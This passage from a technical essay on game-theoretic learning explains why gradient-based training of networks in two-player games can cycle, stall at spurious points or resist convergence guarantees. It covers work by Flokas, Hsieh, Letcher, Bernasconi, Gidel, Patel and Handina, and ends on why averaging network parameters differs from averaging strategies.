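As before, player 1 wants to make (2p − 1)(2q − 1) small and player 2 wants to make it large. The slope of the sigmoid is p(1 − p), so player 1's parameter changes at rate −2p(1 − p)(2q − 1). To find how fast her probability changes, multiply by the slope again:

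$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-2p^2(1-p)^2(2q-1),\qquad \frac{dq}{dt}=2q^2(1-q)^2(2p-1).$$

Now consider the quantity

$$C=\frac{1}{p(1-p)}+\frac{1}{q(1-q)}.$$

The derivative of 1/(p(1 − p)) with respect to p is (2p − 1)/(p²(1 − p)²). Multiplying this by dp/dt cancels the squared factors, so the first term of C changes at rate −2(2p − 1)(2q − 1). The second term changes at rate +2(2p − 1)(2q − 1), so C stays constant. C equals 8 at equilibrium, where p = q = ½, and is larger everywhere else, so players who start away from equilibrium never reach it and go round a closed loop forever. If they start at p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, C is about 15.1, and exploitability swings between 0.4 and 0.69 on every loop.

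Over each lap, both players' strategies still average out to a fair coin. Dividing the equation for dp/dt by 2p²(1 − p)² turns the left side into the rate of change of a function of p alone. That function returns to its starting value after each lap, so 2q − 1 must average zero over the lap, which means q averages 1/2. The same argument shows that p does too.

So far this looks like the xy game, with rounded squares in place of circles. A larger difference is *saturation*, the flattening of the sigmoid at both ends. Its slope is 0.25 at a = 0 but only about 0.0025 at a = 6, where p is about 0.9975. For the same q, the gradient on the parameter is therefore about 100 times weaker at a = 6 than at a = 0, and the strategy moves about 10,000 times more slowly, because the slope enters twice. A player who almost always shows heads takes a very long time to change her strategy, even while she loses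 nearly every round. A lap close to equilibrium takes about 25 units of time, compared with about 860 for a lap that reaches a = 6.

The payoff also fails the convexity conditions. Whenever neither player is at exactly 50%, it has the wrong curvature for the player who is currently losing. The game is therefore not monotone in the parameters, although it is monotone in the probabilities.

With steps of finite size, plain GDA spirals outwards, as it does in the xy game. Written in terms of the parameters,

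$$C=4+e^a+e^{-a}+e^b+e^{-b},$$

which is a convex function. Each GDA step follows the tangent to a level curve of C, and a convex function can only rise along a tangent to its level curve. The extragradient method reverses this drift if its steps are small enough, so its players do approach equilibrium from any given start. But saturation makes them slow. With a step size of 0.1, a lap that reaches a = 6 takes about 8,600 steps and lowers C by only about 1%. In the xy game, the same method with the same step size removes over 99% of the distance to equilibrium in 1,000 steps.

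### Larger hidden games

*Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras, 2019) extends the analysis to networks with more parameters. Its motivation was generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces fake data, such as images, while another learns to distinguish it from real data. The payoff in the paper's games is F(θ)ᵀU G(φ), where θ and φ are the parameters of players 1 and 2, F and G are smooth functions, and U is an ordinary payoff table.

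When each player has two actions, the number of parameters makes little difference. Player 1's parameters always move forwards or backwards along the gradient of p, so they stay on one fixed curve through parameter space. Because p always increases in one direction along that curve, its value determines all of her parameters. The same holds for player 2, so two numbers are enough to describe the state of the game.

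Write p\* and q\* for the equilibrium probabilities, which must lie strictly between 0 and 1. Let s₁(z) be the length of the gradient of p at the point on player 1's curve where p = z, and define s₂ in the same way for player 2. Flokas and colleagues prove that in continuous time the players conserve

$$H=\int_{p^*}^{p}\frac{z-p^*}{s_1(z)^2}\,dz+\int_{q^*}^{q}\frac{z-q^*}{s_2(z)^2}\,dz.$$

For the sigmoid example, this equals (C − 8)/2. The players' strategies repeat a closed loop, and their averages over time converge to equilibrium.

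These results require a *safe* start, meaning that neither player begins where her probability has zero slope and each player's curve passes through her equilibrium probability. With a sigmoid, every start is safe because the slope is never exactly zero and p can reach any value between 0 and 1.

For games with more actions, Flokas and colleagues prove a weaker result. They give each action's probability a separate block of parameters and add terms that push the probabilities to sum to one. With sigmoid outputs, the learners are then *Poincaré recurrent*: from almost every start, they return arbitrarily close to where they began, infinitely often. With finite steps, the conserved quantity never decreases, so learners that start away from equilibrium cannot converge to it. The separate blocks are a severe restriction, since an ordinary policy network computes all its probabilities from shared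 parameters. The theorems also cover only GDA, and the paper leaves open whether better update rules would help.

### Stuck points that are not equilibria

An unsafe start can also make training converge to strategies that have no game-theoretic meaning. This can happen in the matching pennies example if bumpier functions replace the sigmoids. Suppose that as player 1's parameter increases, p rises to a local peak of 0.4, then dips before climbing towards 1, and that q has a local minimum of 0.3 and falls towards 0 only beyond a hump.

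If the players reach p = 0.4 and q = 0.3, both gradients are zero and neither player will move. Player 2 shows tails more often than heads, so player 1 would like to show heads more, but every small change to her parameter lowers p. Player 1 also favours tails, so player 2 would like to show tails more, but every small change to his parameter raises q. Players who start close enough will converge to this point. In the actual game, player 1 could win 0.4 coins per round by always showing heads, instead of losing 0.08, and the exploitability of this pair of strategies is 0.3.

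Flokas and colleagues call such points *spurious equilibria*. They prove that one can construct functions for which a set of starting points with positive volume leads to spurious equilibria, both in continuous time and with a suitable finite step size. This shows that the failure is possible, though not that it is common. It happens because both players still have an incentive under the payoff table to change their probabilities, but no small change to their networks' parameters moves those probabilities in the right direction. In terms of the Jacobian, g is nonzero but Jᵀg is zero.

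### Attractors without a stationary point

People who train a single network usually settle for a *stationary point*, where the gradient is zero, preferably a local minimum, instead of requiring a global minimum. The natural equivalent for games is a pair of parameter settings at which both players' gradients are zero. As the stuck point in matching pennies shows, such a pair may be a poor substitute for an equilibrium. In general games, gradient learners may not reach one at all.

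Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The Limits of Min-Max Optimization Algorithms*, show this with a small change to the xy game. Player x minimizes and player y maximizes

$$xy+\varepsilon\left(\frac{y^2}{2}-\frac{y^4}{4}\right),$$

where ε is a small positive number. Under continuous gradient learning, the squared distance from the origin changes at rate 2ε(y² − y⁴). If ε is small, the players still move in near-circles, and the average of y² − y⁴ around a circle of radius r is r²/2 − 3r⁴/8. This is positive if r² is below 4/3 and negative if it is above. Players inside that circle therefore drift outwards, players outside it drift inwards, and both end up on a loop of radius about 1.15. The only stationary point is the origin, so the loop doesn't contain one.

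The extragradient method solves the xy game, but it doesn't reliably escape this loop. Its inward pull in the xy game comes entirely from its finite step size and is proportional to it. The ε term doesn't depend on the step size, so once the steps are smaller than about ε, the outward drift near the origin is stronger than the inward pull. Hsieh and colleagues prove a general version of this for noisy gradients and steps that shrink towards zero. GDA, extragradient, optimistic updates and their alternating versions all eventually follow the same continuous-time motion. If that motion has an attractor, learners that start near it with small enough steps will converge to it with probability as close to one as desired, whether or not the attractor contains a stationary point.

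A large constant step can change the outcome, but it doesn't help in this game. With ε = 0.01 and a step size of 0.1, the extragradient method converges to the origin. At the origin, the payoff curves upwards in y, so y = 0 is the maximizing player's worst choice nearby. At every pair of parameters in this game, at least one player can do better by making a small change.

Their other main example has a stable stationary point near x = 0.08, y = 0.4, surrounded by two loops. The inner loop repels learners and the outer one attracts them, so learners that start outside the inner loop never enter it, and sizeable gradient noise can push out those that start inside. The stationary point isn't an equilibrium, although Hsieh and colleagues describe it as a desirable solution that existing algorithms are highly unlikely to find. The second derivative of the payoff in y is about +0.37 there, so the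 maximizing player would gain by moving in either direction. The example shows that a stable stationary point can be almost unreachable, but it is weaker evidence that learners miss good solutions.

Several popular second-order methods, which also use the curvature of the payoff, had similar trouble on both examples, as did Adam, a widely used adaptive step-size method for training networks. Averaging the parameters over time made the learners stop at points that were not stationary. The researchers don't think such methods are bound to fail in general, and they don't claim that attractors of this kind are the main cause of failure in GAN training.

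### Letcher's impossibility theorem

A better update rule cannot always solve the problem. Letcher (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization*, shows that in some games no update rule leads to a good outcome. He calls an algorithm *reasonable* if it meets two weak conditions. It can come to rest only where all the players' gradients are zero, and from a random start it must have probability zero of converging to a *strict maximum*. At a strict maximum, every player would lower her own loss by moving her own parameters a little in any direction, so a learner should not converge there.

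Letcher then constructs a two-player game whose only stationary point is a strict maximum. The players' interaction is zero-sum, but each player's loss also includes a private term, and both losses grow without limit as the parameters do. A reasonable algorithm can't converge to the maximum or stop where a player could still improve. If its losses also stay bounded, it must keep moving forever. A single loss can't create this situation, because a continuous loss that grows without limit in every direction always has a global minimum.

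The guarantee still fails when the game has a proper local minimum. Letcher shows that the minimum's region of attraction can be so small that a reasonable algorithm with randomly chosen starting parameters fails to reach it with probability arbitrarily close to one.

His fully zero-sum example is simple enough to check by hand. Player x minimizes and player y maximizes

$$xy-\frac{x^2}{2}+\frac{x^4}{4}+\frac{y^2}{2}-\frac{y^4}{4}.$$

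Under gradient learning, x changes at rate −y + x − x³ and y at rate x + y − y³, so

$$\frac{1}{2}\frac{d}{dt}(x^2+y^2)=x^2+y^2-x^4-y^4.$$

The right side is positive when the players are within distance 1 of the origin (except at the origin) and negative when they are beyond √2. They are therefore trapped in the ring between these distances, and they can never stop there because the only stationary point is the origin. Letcher proves that GDA, extragradient, optimistic updates and a range of other methods, including some that anticipate the opponent's learning, almost surely stay bounded without converging in this game if their learning rates are small. He also ran the same methods 1,000 times in the game with private costs, with a learning rate of 0.01, and every run cycled.

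The zero-sum example has an equilibrium, but no single setting of the parameters can express it. Suppose each player tosses a fair coin to choose between the parameter values +1 and −1. The xy term then averages to zero for both. Against this mixture, player x faces x⁴/4 − x²/2 plus a constant, which is smallest at +1 and −1, and player y faces y²/2 − y⁴/4 plus a constant, which is largest at the same two values, so neither can gain by deviating. The regret argument requires a convex strategy set, and a learner that must hold one value of x at a time can't use such mixtures.

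A policy network for poker is in a better position than player x, since its outputs are probabilities and a large enough network can approximate any mixture of actions at each information set. Letcher's theorem therefore rules out a convergence guarantee that covers all smooth games, but it doesn't show that poker networks must cycle. He leaves open whether such cycles occur in the large games that interest machine learning researchers.

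### How many gradients does it take?

Even where a good stationary point exists, finding it could take too long. For a single function f, gradient descent can find a nearly stationary point in a limited number of steps. Suppose f takes values between 0 and 1 and its gradient changes no faster than its input. Then a gradient step of size 1 lowers f by at least half the squared length of the gradient. As long as the gradient is longer than ε, each step lowers f by more than ε²/2. Since f can't fall by more than 1 in total, gradient descent must find a point with a gradient no longer than ε within 2/ε² steps. For ε = 0.01, that is at most 20,000 steps, however many parameters f has.

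The argument depends on a quantity that improves at every step, but with two players, one player's moves lower f and the other's raise it. Letcher proves that no continuous measure of progress exists for a reasonable algorithm whose parameters stay bounded in his games.

Complexity theorists study this problem with each player choosing d numbers between 0 and 1. A pair of choices is *ε-stationary* if neither player's estimated gain, calculated from her gradient, exceeds ε for any move within her range. At least one such pair always exists, but proving this doesn't necessarily give a fast way to find one.

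The class PPAD contains search problems whose solutions must exist but may be hard to find. Every problem in PPAD, including the search for a Nash equilibrium, reduces to *End-of-the-Line*. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) uses this problem as its starting point. It involves a vast set of points joined by arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and one out of it. Two short programs compute the next and previous points for any given point. One known point has an arrow out but none in, so it is the start of a line, and the task is to find another point where a line starts or stops. There must be one, because the set is finite and the line can't loop back on itself. But if each point has a 100-digit binary name, there are about 10³⁰ points, and following the arrows could take nearly that many steps. A problem is *PPAD-hard*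 if every problem in the class reduces to it, so a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for the whole class.

Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis proved in 2021 that finding stationary points is PPAD-hard if the players have *joint constraints*, under which one player's choice limits what the other may choose. Their proof uses a constraint that keeps the players' choices, x and y, close together. For a payoff such as (x − y)·F(x), where F is any smooth function that returns a list of d numbers, both players' gradients are then close to F(x) apart from their signs. Finding a stationary point therefore means solving a problem about F, and F can encode any problem in PPAD.

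Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints*, simplified the proof and found that the problem remains hard even when the payoff is a polynomial that is quadratic in x and linear in y. Known algorithms handle such payoffs efficiently when the players choose independently, so the difficulty came from the coupled constraints. That limited the result's relevance to deep learning, because two agents training separate networks can each choose any parameters regardless of what the other chooses.

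In February 2026, Bernasconi and Castiglioni removed this limitation by proving that the problem is still PPAD-hard with *product constraints*, where each player's range is fixed in advance. Hardness proofs for Nash equilibrium often use games that reward one player for imitating the other. This technique fails in a zero-sum game because the other player is rewarded equally for avoiding imitation.

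The proof encodes the signals in a logic circuit as distances between the two players' values. Each wire has its own group of variables, and it carries a 1 if the players' values are far apart and a 0 if they are close. The payoff rewards the players for keeping these signals consistent with the circuit's gates. If a signal is wrongly 0, the players' values are close together, as the joint constraints used to require, and those values then solve a second hard problem built into the payoff. Any stationary point therefore solves one of two PPAD-hard problems.

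This result still assumes that PPAD problems have no fast algorithms. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, May 2026) proves a bound without this assumption. The bound applies to any algorithm that queries the payoff and its gradient at points of its choice, even with unlimited computation between queries. If the required ε shrinks like a suitable fixed power of 1/d, then in the worst case the number of queries grows exponentially with some power of d. This remains true if the algorithm can also query second derivatives, or any fixed number of higher ones.

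Minimization has a method that finds stationary points of every smooth function in a manageable number of steps. Together, the two 2026 results show that nobody will find an equivalent for min-max problems. We learn much less from them about any particular pair of networks. With the published constants, even the smallest function in the May proof gives each player more than 10⁶⁰ variables and requires an error below 10⁻⁸⁰. A tighter construction could probably make these numbers less extreme. But the theorem describes how the problem scales, and it doesn't imply that a game between two networks of realistic size takes an infeasible number of gradient evaluations. The paper also leaves open whether a fixed accuracy, such as ε = 0.01, can be reached with a number of queries that grows only polynomially in d.

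All the negative results about general smooth functions, including Letcher's and those of Hsieh and colleagues, are worst-case results, and games that people care about may have structure that makes them easier. For example, if the payoff is concave in the maximizing player's variables, efficient algorithms find stationary points even when it isn't convex in the minimizing player's variables. Letcher lists other special cases with global guarantees, including two-player zero-sum linear-quadratic games.

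A hidden game has a convex-concave game beneath the networks, and neither hardness theorem establishes that hidden games are hard. This structure also gives a simple way to rule out spurious stationary points. If small parameter changes can move a player's strategy in every permitted direction, then Jᵀg can be zero only if no small change of strategy would help her. In a convex-concave game, a player who can't gain from a small change can't gain from a large one either, so if both players meet this condition, the stationary point is a Nash equilibrium. The stuck players in the bumpy version of matching pennies don't meet it because their Jacobians are zero. A network with many more parameters than outputs has far more ways to meet it.

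## Do larger networks restore the guarantees?

Extra parameters can remove the points where training gets stuck in the examples Flokas and colleagues constructed, but a guarantee also requires that an equilibrium exist among the policies the networks can express and that training find it. Even a player that reaches this equilibrium might have done better with a smaller network, because opponents respond to what the player is able to do.

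### Can the networks express an equilibrium?

The minimax theorem covers strategy sets that contain every mixture of their members. Suppose the players in rock-paper-scissors may use only deterministic policies. Whatever player 1 commits to, player 2 has a policy that beats it, so player 1 can guarantee herself no more than −1. Whatever player 2 commits to, player 1 can beat it too. So

$$\max_x\min_y u(x,y)=-1,\qquad \min_y\max_x u(x,y)=+1.$$

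At an equilibrium these two numbers would have to be equal, so no pair of deterministic policies is an equilibrium.

Policy networks output probabilities, which narrows the gap between the maximin and minimax values but doesn't always close it. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, networks might be so limited that they can represent only three mixes, each playing one action 40% of the time and the other two 30% each. The mix that favours paper wins 0.01 per round on average against the mix that favours rock, and each of the three mixes loses to one of the others by the same margin. The maximin and minimax values are now −0.01 and +0.01. There is still no equilibrium, but a player who picks any of these mixes loses at most 0.01 per round on average against the others.

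*A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games* (Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2021) proves that large networks can make this gap as small as desired in a broad class of hidden games. The payoff must be linear in what each network computes, which may be a function or a probability distribution over actions. The proof first lets each player use any mixture of small networks. The set of mixtures is convex, so if the parameters are bounded, a standard extension of the minimax theorem gives an equilibrium. This equilibrium may need a very large collection of networks for each player.

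They then show that a limited number of networks is enough. Suppose player 1 draws K networks at random from her equilibrium mixture and gives them equal weight. Against any one opponent, her average payoff will typically be off by about 1/√K of the payoff range. It has to be accurate against every opponent at once, and the number of meaningfully different opponents grows exponentially with their parameter count p. To come within ε of the equilibrium payoff against all of them, she needs at most

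$$K=\frac{4D^2p}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{6RL}{\varepsilon^2}$$

networks, where D is the payoff range, R is a bound on the size of the parameters and L measures how fast the payoff changes with them.

The last step merges the K networks into one. If the networks compute ordinary functions, a wider network can contain all of them side by side and average their outputs. If they represent distributions, each one turns a random number z between 0 and 1 into an action. A larger network can merge two of these by sending 2z to the first when z is below ½ and 2z − 1 to the second when z is above ½. Each network then produces the action for half of all draws, just as if a coin toss had chosen between them. The proof uses ReLU networks, whose units output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. These networks compute continuous functions, so the switch at ½ has to be a steep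 ramp. A small share of draws fall on the ramp, which causes an error of at most 1/R.

This trick also works in games with many moves if the agent draws z once at the start and keeps it. Gidel and colleagues give AlphaStar as an example. Its policy takes an extra input describing an opening, sampled from expert human games.

The sizes in the theorem are large. Suppose payoffs range from 0 to 1, each small network has 1,000 parameters, and the logarithm is about 10. To guarantee a payoff within 0.1 of the equilibrium value, the formula gives 4 million small networks, or about 4 billion parameters after merging. The true requirement can be much smaller. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, one network that outputs the uniform mix is enough.

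The guarantee also covers only opponents that use the small networks. An opponent with a network as large as the merged one might still exploit it, so the theorem doesn't bound exploitability in the usual sense. It also doesn't imply that training will find the merged network. Gidel and colleagues tested training on a smoothed version of Colonel Blotto, a game in which two players divide equal armies among several battlefields and try to win as many as they can. With three battlefields, they trained one pair of networks with four hidden layers of 16 units each, using GDA with the Adam optimizer. Over 40 runs, the amount that an approximate best response could win fell during training. The agents learned to avoid splitting their troops evenly or sending them all to one place, both of which are easy to beat. Each network had 16 random inputs, although the theorem allows only one, which suggests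 that this condition comes from the proof technique. The game is very small, though, and the best response was found by gradient ascent against 5,000 sampled strategies.

Farnia and Ozdaglar raised the question of existence for GANs in their 2020 paper *Do GANs Always Have Nash Equilibria?* Gidel and colleagues list them among researchers who argue that even a local Nash equilibrium, where no player gains from a small change in strategy, may be the wrong target.

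### Why very wide networks are easy to train

When a single network minimizes a loss, there is a good explanation of why size helps. Suppose it has to match n target numbers. Let r be the list of its errors, and let J be its Jacobian, which now has one row for each of the n outputs. The loss is ‖r‖²/2 and its gradient is Jᵀr. Under continuous gradient descent,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\frac{\|r\|^2}{2}=-\|J^{\top}r\|^2\le-\sigma^2\|r\|^2,$$

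where σ, the smallest singular value of J, is the largest number for which ‖Jᵀr‖ ≥ σ‖r‖ holds for every r. If σ stays above some positive level, the loss falls exponentially to zero, although it isn't convex in the parameters.

This is a case of the *Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition*. A loss ℓ with minimum ℓ\* satisfies it if, for some positive μ,

$$\|\nabla\ell\|^2\ge 2\mu\,(\ell-\ell^*)$$

everywhere. The gradient can then be small only where the loss is already close to its minimum, so gradient descent can't get stuck anywhere else. For the squared error above, μ is σ².

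The network needs at least n parameters for σ to be positive at all, and σ also has to stay positive while the parameters move. Fortunately, they don't need to move far. The length of r falls at least σ times as fast as the parameters travel, so the total distance they travel is at most the initial error divided by σ. Suppose σ starts at σ₀ and the Jacobian changes by at most β per unit of distance. Then σ stays above σ₀/2 within a distance of σ₀/(2β) from the start. In that region the parameters travel at most 2‖r₀‖/σ₀, where r₀ is the initial list of errors, so they never leave it if

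$$\|r_0\|<\frac{\sigma_0^2}{4\beta}.$$

With suitable random starting weights, σ₀ grows roughly as the square root of the network's width while β hardly changes, so a wide enough network meets the condition. The matrix JJᵀ, which governs the network's training, is called the *neural tangent kernel*. In the limit of infinite width, this matrix stays constant during training, and the network learns like a linear model with fixed features.

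### From one network to two

Games are harder because one player's progress can undo the other's. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, give what they believe is the first convergence guarantee for hidden games between two-layer networks. Let F and G be the lists of outputs that the players' networks produce on their datasets. Player 1 minimizes and player 2 maximizes

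$$\mathcal{L}(F,G)=I_1(F)+I_2(F,G)-I_3(G).$$

The coupling term I₂ is linear in F and in G, like the payoff in a table game. The individual terms I₁ and I₃ are strongly convex, meaning they curve upwards by at least a fixed amount μ in every direction. They make the game strongly monotone, as the term (μ/2)(x² − y²) does for the xy game.

If both Jacobians have a positive smallest singular value, the payoff satisfies the PL condition in each player's parameters when the other player's are fixed. Any point where both gradients are zero is then a Nash equilibrium. Simultaneous GDA can still diverge under this two-sided condition, so Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis use alternating updates, for which Yang, Kiyavash and He proved convergence in 2020. The 2020 proof assumes the PL condition holds everywhere, so Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis also have to show that the networks keep satisfying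 it as they train.

The argument resembles the one for a single network, but there is no loss that both players reduce. Its place is taken by the quantity

$$P_t=\Bigl[\max_{\phi}\mathcal{L}(\theta_t,\phi)-\mathcal{L}^*\Bigr]+\lambda\Bigl[\max_{\phi}\mathcal{L}(\theta_t,\phi)-\mathcal{L}(\theta_t,\phi_t)\Bigr],$$

where θ_t and φ_t are the players' parameters after t steps, 𝓛\* is the payoff at equilibrium and λ is a positive constant. The first bracket measures how much more than the equilibrium payoff player 1 would concede to a best response. The second measures how much player 2 could still gain by switching to one. With suitable step sizes, P shrinks by at least a constant factor c < 1 at each step, and the length of step t is at most √α c^(t/2) √P₀ for some constant α. Adding up this geometric series bounds the length of the whole path:

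$$\text{path length}\le\frac{\sqrt{\alpha P_0}}{1-\sqrt{c}}.$$

If c is 0.99, for example, the players travel at most about 200 times the bound on their first step.

As before, the Jacobians stay well behaved within a certain distance of the starting point, so the proof has to make the path shorter than that distance. Small random starting weights keep the networks' initial outputs and gradients small, which limits P₀. Extra width then enlarges the safe region enough to contain the whole path. With high probability, the players converge exponentially fast to equilibrium if each network's hidden layer has at least about

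$$\mu^2\,\frac{n^3}{d}$$

units, ignoring constants and logarithms, where n is the number of data points and d is the number of inputs to the network. With μ = 1, a thousand data points and a hundred inputs, this is 10 million hidden units for each player. Ten times as much data requires a thousand times the width.

The paper's main text contrasts this cubic growth with linear growth for minimization, though its appendix cites minimization results with widths of about n^(3/2) and √n. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis attribute the greater width to the more general payoffs they allow, which make the path harder to control. The cubic width is enough for their proof, but the paper does not show that training fails at smaller widths.

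They also note that a small P₀ means the starting networks are already "mildly close" to equilibrium. That limits what the theorem can explain, because self-play agents usually start from random play that any competent opponent would beat.

The paper's only experiment uses a related game in which the networks' weights are random and fixed and each player adjusts five numbers that she feeds into her network, so it doesn't test the theorem about training weights. Two such players, using alternating GDA, converged to the uniform mix in rock-paper-scissors. The payoff included a penalty for deviating from that same mix, which pulled the players towards it.

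### Checking the theorem against deep reinforcement learning

Deep reinforcement learning agents meet some of the theorem's conditions, or could easily be made to, but they fail the most important ones.

| The theorem assumes | Deep reinforcement learning agents |
|---|---|
| Two-layer networks with smooth activation functions | Usually have more layers, often with ReLU units, which have a kink at zero |
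| A fixed dataset | Collect new data as they train, from situations that depend on both players' policies |
| A strongly convex term for each player | Have one only if the designer adds a penalty, which generally moves the equilibrium |
| A known coupling that is linear in each network's outputs | Learn about payoffs by playing, and face payoffs that are usually nonlinear if a player moves more than once |
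| Exact gradients and alternating updates | Estimate gradients from sampled games, but can easily alternate |
| Gaussian starting weights with limited variance | Usually start with weights of about the right size |

Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis regard the architecture as the main gap between their theorem and practice. They expect that ReLU can replace the smooth activation functions, and they leave deeper networks and games with more players to future work. The fixed dataset looks like a more serious problem for reinforcement learning.

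The Jacobian in the proof has a row for every output at every data point, and its smallest singular value can be positive only if the network has at least as many parameters as there are rows. On that dataset, such a network can behave like a table, because it can change any one output without changing the others. But no network could have a parameter for every information set in no-limit hold'em, so small parameter changes can't produce every combination of policy changes across the whole game.

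A designer could apply the theorem to only the situations the agents have met so far. The equilibrium would then hold only for a game restricted to those situations, and an opponent could gain by steering play elsewhere. New data would also change the game and raise the required network width. Training may still succeed, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

The linear coupling fails for a different reason. Suppose a player wins only if she goes left at both of her moves. If her network goes left with probabilities p₁ and p₂, she wins with probability p₁p₂, which is neither linear nor concave in those outputs. Mixing whole policies through a random input would avoid this, but the network in the theorem has no such input and its outputs enter the payoff directly.

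A penalty can supply the strongly convex terms, but the bound on the number of training steps grows like (L/μ)³, where L measures how fast the gradients of the hidden payoff can change. Making the penalty ten times weaker would bring the equilibrium closer to that of the original game but could multiply the bound by a thousand. The required width falls with μ², so weakening the penalty would allow a narrower network at the expense of longer training.

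The condition on starting weights is easier to meet. The product of the standard deviations of the two layers' weights must be at most about 1/√(dm), where m is the number of hidden units. LeCun initialization, a common scheme, gives exactly this product, and He initialization gives twice as much.

### When a larger network leaves its player worse off

Even if larger networks solved the problems of existence and convergence, a larger policy class could still hurt the learner in a general-sum game. *Understanding Model Selection for Learning in Strategic Environments* (Handina and Mazumdar, 2024) shows that this can happen even with unlimited data and players who always reach equilibrium. It can't happen in a single-agent problem under the same assumptions, because the learner can always choose a policy from the smaller class.

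A more expressive model can increase a learner's loss at equilibrium. Suppose a learner chooses θ to minimize (θ − 1)²/2 + e²/2, while an opponent chooses e to minimize (e − θ)²/2. The learner's best choice is θ = 1 whatever the opponent does, and the opponent's best choice is e = θ. In the only Nash equilibrium, both choose 1 and the learner's loss is ½. If a less expressive model limits the learner to θ ≤ ½, both choose ½ and its loss falls to ¼. With the larger model, the learner would have an incentive to raise θ back to 1, and the opponent would then raise e to match. A limit of θ ≤ 0 would be too restrictive, because the learner's loss would return to ½.

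Handina and Mazumdar prove that a learner can restrict her model class and get a strictly lower loss at the new equilibrium whenever the game meets certain conditions. The game must be strongly monotone, with smooth losses that are jointly convex in both players' choices, and the opponent's best response must change when the learner's choice does. The original equilibrium must lie in the interior of the learner's model class. It must also fail to be *Pareto optimal*, meaning that some other pair of choices would lower the learner's loss without raising the opponent's.

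They built an extreme case for multi-agent reinforcement learning, a game with 50 states in a chain. One of the learner's two actions is always better for her, and she earns more in later states. But only the opponent can move the game forward, and the opponent gains from doing so only if the learner plays her better action with a probability below some threshold, which falls along the chain. A learner who can play any policy always plays the better action, so the game stays where it is. As the researchers restricted her to policies closer to an even split between the two actions, her equilibrium payoff broadly increased, although not at every step. They designed the payoffs to produce this result, so it shows that the effect is possible but not how common it is in ordinary games.

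In their regression example, a learner predicts an outcome y = βᵀx from two features, x, that follow a standard normal distribution. The people who supply the data all shift their features by the same vector e, which they choose to make her average prediction as high as possible. She fits her model after they have shifted. If her model is linear, their best shift has length 1 and her expected squared error is 0.5‖β‖². If she adds a bump-shaped term, exp(−‖x‖²), with its own weight, they shift by about 3.4 and her error rises to 0.78‖β‖².

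For any given shift, the larger model is at least as accurate. At a shift of 3.4, the linear model would have an error of about 0.92‖β‖². She does worse with the larger model only because it leads people to choose a larger shift. They also do worse, since the average prediction they achieve falls from 0.5‖β‖ to about 0.23‖β‖. In this example, unlike in the theorem, the players move in sequence, so the example is a separate demonstration of the same effect.

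In a third example, some people who object to a classifier's use of certain features respond by supplying random data. Suppose there are two possible labels and a classifier without those features would be wrong 10% of the time. The proof implies that once more than 20% of the data is random, the learner does better to drop those features, because everyone then supplies honest data.

To exploit this effect, a learner would have to find the right restriction, but the proof constructs it from the opponent's loss, which she may not know. Handina and Mazumdar propose that she choose among a fixed list of model classes by trial. She trains with each until play is close to equilibrium, discards the clearly worse ones, and gives the rest longer runs. They prove that this identifies the best class with high probability, but only in strongly monotone games where the opponent also learns by stochastic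 gradient descent.

Two-player zero-sum games are exempt. If X is the set of policies that player 1's network can express, her equilibrium payoff is the largest value of

$$\min_y u(x,y)$$

over the policies x in X. Adding policies to X can't lower this maximum, so a larger network can't hurt her at equilibrium. It may still hurt her in practice if it is harder to train, and a larger network for her opponent can reduce her payoff.

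Self-play experiments fit this exemption. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 agents on Hex, a board game in which two players take turns placing tokens, each trying to connect two opposite sides of the board. The agents used AlphaZero, an algorithm that combines self-play with a search of possible future moves. Their networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons, and the boards from 3×3 to 9×9.

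Among the best agents for each amount of training computation, a tenfold increase in computation raised an agent's rating by about 500 Elo points until it approached perfect play. An agent with twice as much computation as its opponent won about two thirds of their games. On every board size, the best agents matched MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. Handina and Mazumdar cite later work by Neumann and Gros that also found regular improvement with scale in zero-sum multi-agent reinforcement learning.

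Jones varied network size together with the length of training, so the 500-point figure measures the benefit of more computation, not size alone. Elo ratings also assume that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C, so they would be uninformative in rock-paper-scissors. The comparison with MoHex avoids this problem, but it doesn't test how the agents respond to unusual moves that a perfect player would never make.

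The existence of an equilibrium is also easy to guarantee in Hex. Both players see the whole board and nothing is random, so the game has an equilibrium in deterministic policies. A network therefore doesn't need to represent a mixture of policies, as it would in poker.

The overparameterization theorem also cannot explain these agents' strength. On the 9×9 board, Jones trained agents for up to 2 billion samples, using networks with at most 1,024 neurons per layer. If every sample counted as a separate data point, the theorem's formula with μ = 1 would require more than 10²⁵ hidden units.

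## Can the averaging that the proofs rely on be done with networks?

In fictitious play and counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), the players' average strategies converge to equilibrium, while their latest strategies may keep cycling. A program that stores strategies in tables can compute the average from a running total, but training a deep agent leaves one network, which holds only the last strategy.

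### Averaging parameters is not averaging strategies

Averaging the parameters of the networks produced during training does not generally average their policies. Suppose a player bets with a probability equal to the sigmoid of a single parameter. She bets 98% of the time when the parameter is 4 and 12% of the time when it is −2. If she uses each policy half the time, she bets 55% of the time. But the average of the two parameters is 1, and with that parameter she bets 73% of the time.

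Networks with hidden units can do worse, because different parameters can compute the same function. For example, suppose a network has one input z and two ReLU units, which compute max(0, z) and max(0, −z). The network subtracts the second from the first, so it outputs z. Swapping the two units gives a network with different parameters and the same output. Averaging the parameters of these two networks makes every weight zero, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input.

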